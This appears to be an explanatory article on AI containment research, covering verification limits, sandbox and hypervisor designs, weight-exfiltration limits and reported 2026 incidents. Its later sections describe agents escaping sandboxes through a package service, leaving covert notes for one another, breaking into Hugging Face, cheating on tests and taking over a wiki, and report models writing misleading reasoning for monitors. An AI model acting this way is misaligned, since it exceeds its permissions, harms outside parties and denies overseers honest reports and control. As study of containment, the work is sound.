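### Systems that change themselves

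*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI after it is built. It proposes building AI systems from a limited set of operations already proved safe, and guaranteeing that every system eventually halts.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this covers only a fixed system, while an AI that rewrites its own code may become something nobody has checked. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system now certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next change. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

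Like the earlier theorems, this still allows operators to be cautious by requiring a new proof for each change and refusing any change without one, though they may turn down many good improvements. A guarantee about the container, such as Moon and Varshney's, still holds when the AI changes because it doesn't depend on what the AI is like.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes a way to use a containment failure as a warning. Developers would give an AI the goal of shutting itself down and put it in an inner box, with the shutdown button out of reach. An AI able to break out would press the button, and its developers would know to stop building stronger systems. The paper offers an informal theorem that developers who follow this plan would never create a dangerous AI. The theorem assumes that an AI able to escape the inner box comes before a dangerous one, that developers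 finish testing it before trying anything stronger, that it presses the button at once, and that the developers then stop. The paper calls these assumptions "rather strong", and the last depends on the developers' conduct, which a proof about software cannot guarantee.

### The price of caution

Pérez-Acle measured how many safe machines a cautious filter rejects, using toy machines small enough to classify exactly. One crude filter rejected any machine that contained the forbidden operation, even if the machine could never reach it. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

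Guarding against leaks meant rejecting more of the safe machines. A filter that rejected any machine able to publish anything accepted 35.3% of the safe three-state machines and 10.9% of the safe five-state ones. The machines it accepted were all silent, so they could not have given their users any information.

Better filters reject fewer programs. More careful methods certified 98.2% of 483,641 very short programs for safety. For confidentiality, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status Pérez-Acle could establish. He found no such easy gains against programs written to defeat a filter. He showed how to construct, for every filter that never passes an unsafe program, a safe program about as long as the filter that the filter will never approve. The program searches for the filter's approval of itself and would do the forbidden thing if it found that approval.

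## Containers for working AI systems

Laboratories now have AI systems to test and cannot wait for a filter that certifies each one as safe. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Yampolskiy and two co-authors, examines whether containers practical enough for a competitive team to use could still reduce the danger.

### A container for tests

The paper's main example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to 2,147,483,647 (2³¹ − 1), the largest number that fits in the space reserved for it. A capable AI might find the same bugs, then attack the computer running the game, where a larger number might fit. It would break out of two restricted environments to raise its score, without any desire for freedom.

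The paper lists six things a container should do:

- block every input and output that the developers did not intend, including radio interference from the hardware and deleted files still readable on a disk
- keep the AI from controlling, or even knowing about, the logs that record its behaviour
- support tripwires, which are automatic checks that stop the AI if it seems to be malfunctioning or enters a part of the computer it should not use
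- make every test repeatable, so that researchers can run it again and study anything odd
- restore the hardware to a clean state after each test
- stop tests that run at the same time from passing information to one another

Lampson's note addresses problems similar to those in the items on channels, resets and simultaneous tests. The other three items are mainly meant to keep the results trustworthy. An air gap does not help with these, because an AI with no network connection can still falsify the log that researchers read before deciding whether to release the AI.

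Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, checked a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandbox and virtual-machine product they looked at had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They therefore recommended several different kinds of barriers, one inside another, with alarms to warn developers when an inner one fails.

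Precautions also have to be practical enough for people to use. The 2016 paper calls a measure light if it adds little burden, such as keeping an off switch within reach, and heavy if it severely limits what the AI can do, as Yampolskiy's multiple-choice questions would. According to the paper, research at the time needed only light measures, but these would probably not be enough for an AI able to improve itself.

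Babcock and colleagues agreed with Vinge that confinement would not last. They wanted it only for developing and testing AI systems whose values would eventually make them safe without a container.

### Layers borrowed from nuclear power

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, collected more than 50 proposed safety measures and arranged them in levels, like the defences of a nuclear power plant. The innermost level is a design that fails safely. The second limits the AI's abilities and uses monitors that switch it off at the first sign of rebellion. The third isolates the AI from the outside world, and the last provides ways to stop an AI that has escaped.

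The inner levels matter most in this comparison. A reactor's operators rely on keeping the chain reaction steady, because the concrete building around it could not withstand a nuclear explosion. Turchin likewise thought that a container could hold an AI of roughly human level but not a superintelligence, so its main purpose should be to keep the AI from becoming superintelligent.

Turchin supposed that about 30 measures each had a 90% chance of failing. If they failed independently, they would all fail only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). But Turchin also reported Yudkowsky's objection to such calculations, that an agent capable enough to defeat one barrier may be capable enough to defeat them all.

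Turchin expected any container to fail eventually, so he advised using the AI as rarely as possible. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, people can ask 1,000 questions with about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With 100,000 questions, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. This advice might suit an oracle that people consult about a few major problems, but a commercial system answers far more than 100,000 questions.

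### Hardware designed for a prisoner

A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. It normally shares processor cores with the programs it supervises, which makes side channels such as VMScape possible. Mickens, Radway and Netravali's *Guillotine* (2025) proposed a hypervisor with its own cores and memory, and no wiring that would let the AI model reach them.

The hypervisor could pause the model, read its memory and erase any traces the model had left in the processor. To use a disk or a network, the model would have to leave a request in shared memory, and the hypervisor would decide whether to carry it out. The hypervisor is much like the trusted supervisor in Lampson's note, except that it runs on a different processor from the program it confines.

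Guillotine has six levels of isolation. At the lowest, the model works normally under supervision. At the third, it loses every input and output but stays powered so that people can examine it. At the highest, the operators destroy the hardware by fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse.

The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but cannot relax it. Of the seven administrators who oversee the system, five must agree to relax the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. An AI that had won over four administrators therefore could not gain more freedom, and the other three could still shut it down.

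Mickens and colleagues cited Yampolskiy's paper for the history of the problem and believed their own paper was the first to work out confinement in detail at the level of computer systems. They described a design rather than a working machine. They left open how to build the detector for model misbehavior, although the whole system relies on it. If the detector classified a harmful answer as normal, the answer would reach its reader through a permitted channel.

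### Capping the flow of data

Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of channels that a customer could not afford to close. AI companies have begun to apply a similar limit to all data leaving the servers that hold their models' weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls of this kind, which the company introduced with Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic did not publish its limit. Suppose it were one megabit (a million bits) a second:

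| What leaves the servers | Size in bits | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 | 0.0003 seconds |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| A 500-page book | 12 million | 12 seconds |
| One terabyte of weights | 8 trillion | 93 days |

A thief would have to go unnoticed for three months to take the weights, but could take the key at once. The delay also depends on the size of the copy. Turchin, who had suggested making an AI's program too large to leak, warned that the AI might compress itself. Weights compressed to a quarter of a terabyte would take 23 days to steal.

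Anthropic called the controls experimental. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, and thought it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks. The controls were meant to stop human thieves such as criminal groups, but not the most sophisticated attackers, including states that target Anthropic specifically. An AI trying to copy its own weights out would face the same limits.

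*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from a non-profit group that works with engineers from the leading laboratories, proposes stricter controls. It would keep the weights in enclaves inside an air-gapped network and use hardware to limit how much data can leave, so that the limit would hold even if nobody noticed a theft. Anyone who needed to move more data would have to carry it out on encrypted storage devices.

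This works only if the weights are much larger than the output people need. If 100 million people each receive 10,000 bytes of text a day from a model, the total is a terabyte a day. A limit that allowed this would also allow a one-terabyte model to be copied out every day. The draft standard is meant mainly for laboratories that use their most capable models internally for research, where the output can be much smaller. It suggests reducing that output further by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only the results. The draft contains no measures specifically against a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend), though Thiergart and colleagues expected the defences against spies to address much of that danger.

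### Agents with tools

An AI agent today is split across machines, unlike the prisoner Vinge imagined in one house with a narrow connection to its masters. The weights stay on guarded servers, while the agent's commands run elsewhere, usually in a sandbox on a rented virtual machine. Limiting how much data can leave the servers protects the weights but does almost nothing to restrict the commands, which may be only a few hundred characters long.

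Developers also open the sandbox on purpose. An agent that repairs software has to download other people's code, install it and test the result, so developers give it network access, tools and passwords. Turchin wrote in 2021 that an AI without internet access would be useless, and that nobody could make that access read-only, because even looking something up involves sending a request.

OpenAI's test environment cut many agents off from the internet but let them use an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI later wrote that its controls had "balanced security and utility" given its understanding of the threat at the time.

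### The escape of July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how that compromise failed. From May, agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another in the package service, and some reached the internet. In July, agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some internal data and copied four private collections of code. They also gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

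The agents were trying to pass the test. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing. The Mario example had anticipated much of this ten years earlier, including an AI that attacks the computers around a test to score well on it.

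The incident also breached several of the 2016 requirements. Separate tests exchanged information, and the scores no longer measured what OpenAI wanted them to. A monitoring tool did raise an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using the package service as a message board, but decided they did not need to stop the test. After the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board and internet access. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in a day later.

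Rebuilding the service was the kind of reset the 2016 paper calls for, but it did not reset the model. The agents that set up the second message board ran on a model that had been in training while the first board was in use. OpenAI found that probing of the environment's limits had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had rewarded it.

Turchin had hoped to catch an AI at the moment it turned against its owners, before it learned to hide its thoughts. The agents' written reasoning gives this idea some support. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "potentially outside intended scope", but the attack continued. OpenAI found much of the evidence only when it reviewed the records again with better monitoring tools. It has since put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning and promised more isolated sandboxes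 and tighter control of internet access and weights.

OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the results are a poor guide to how often its public products would behave this way. OpenAI said the safeguards on those products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

### Other incidents

In September 2026 outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a disused German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the decade before the agents added roughly 17,000 posts. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents used it to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests.

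OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki incident. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the incident similar to cases it had already shared. It also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that the company needed to expand its own disclosure practices.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also saw models escape from sandboxes during internal tests. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its security tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One of the 19 was an attempt to put malicious code into a public software project.

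*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a 2026 catalogue, includes 24 incidents found in public documents, most of them probably from real use rather than tests. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's own reports on its models. That may only mean that Anthropic publishes more, so such figures can't be used to compare companies reliably.

### Models the companies have not released

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates and said the models had advanced so quickly that they were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

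The sources were anonymous and the article does not describe the tests. "Contain or control" could mean that models broke out of sandboxes, that they ignored instructions inside them, or both. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, the period when Turchin hoped a rebellious AI's thoughts would be readable may already be ending.

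An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage. It also cited a delay in training a recent model, which had allowed more time for security work.

An unreleased model may still be unconfined. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release a system it called Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for programming, agentic work and producing data. A model used this way can affect a company's software and its later models even if no customer ever uses it.

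### Testing the early predictions

The incidents support Lampson's warning that designers will overlook channels, since OpenAI provided the package service as a source of software and the agents used it as a storage channel. The incidents also support the view that usefulness weakens confinement, because the agents got out through a service OpenAI provided to help them work.

They also weaken the reply to Chalmers that nobody has to build an AI that wants to leave. OpenAI did not intend to build one, but its agents left because they expected to find test answers outside.

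There is much less evidence about persuasion. Yudkowsky expected the human guard to be the weak point, but OpenAI's agents got out through software flaws and did not need anyone's permission. The incidents also did not involve advice with a hidden effect, like that of Vinge's prisoner. Today's systems might be capable of persuading a guard or giving such advice, but these cases do not show that they are.

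The failed containers were also far less restrictive than those the early writers discussed. No laboratory has reported an escape from a simulated world whose inhabitants know nothing of people, or through a channel that carries one bit at a time. An AI's escape from a sandbox connected to a shared service is weak evidence about whether either of these would fail.

No one can yet test a container on AI++. Mills reported that even the unreleased models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in nearly every field, and a container that holds today's models might not hold a system that had. The known escapes may also be a poor guide to future ones, because these agents were easy to notice. They crashed the service they depended on and left thousands of posts on a public website. A more capable system might escape without doing either, and its escape would go unrecorded.
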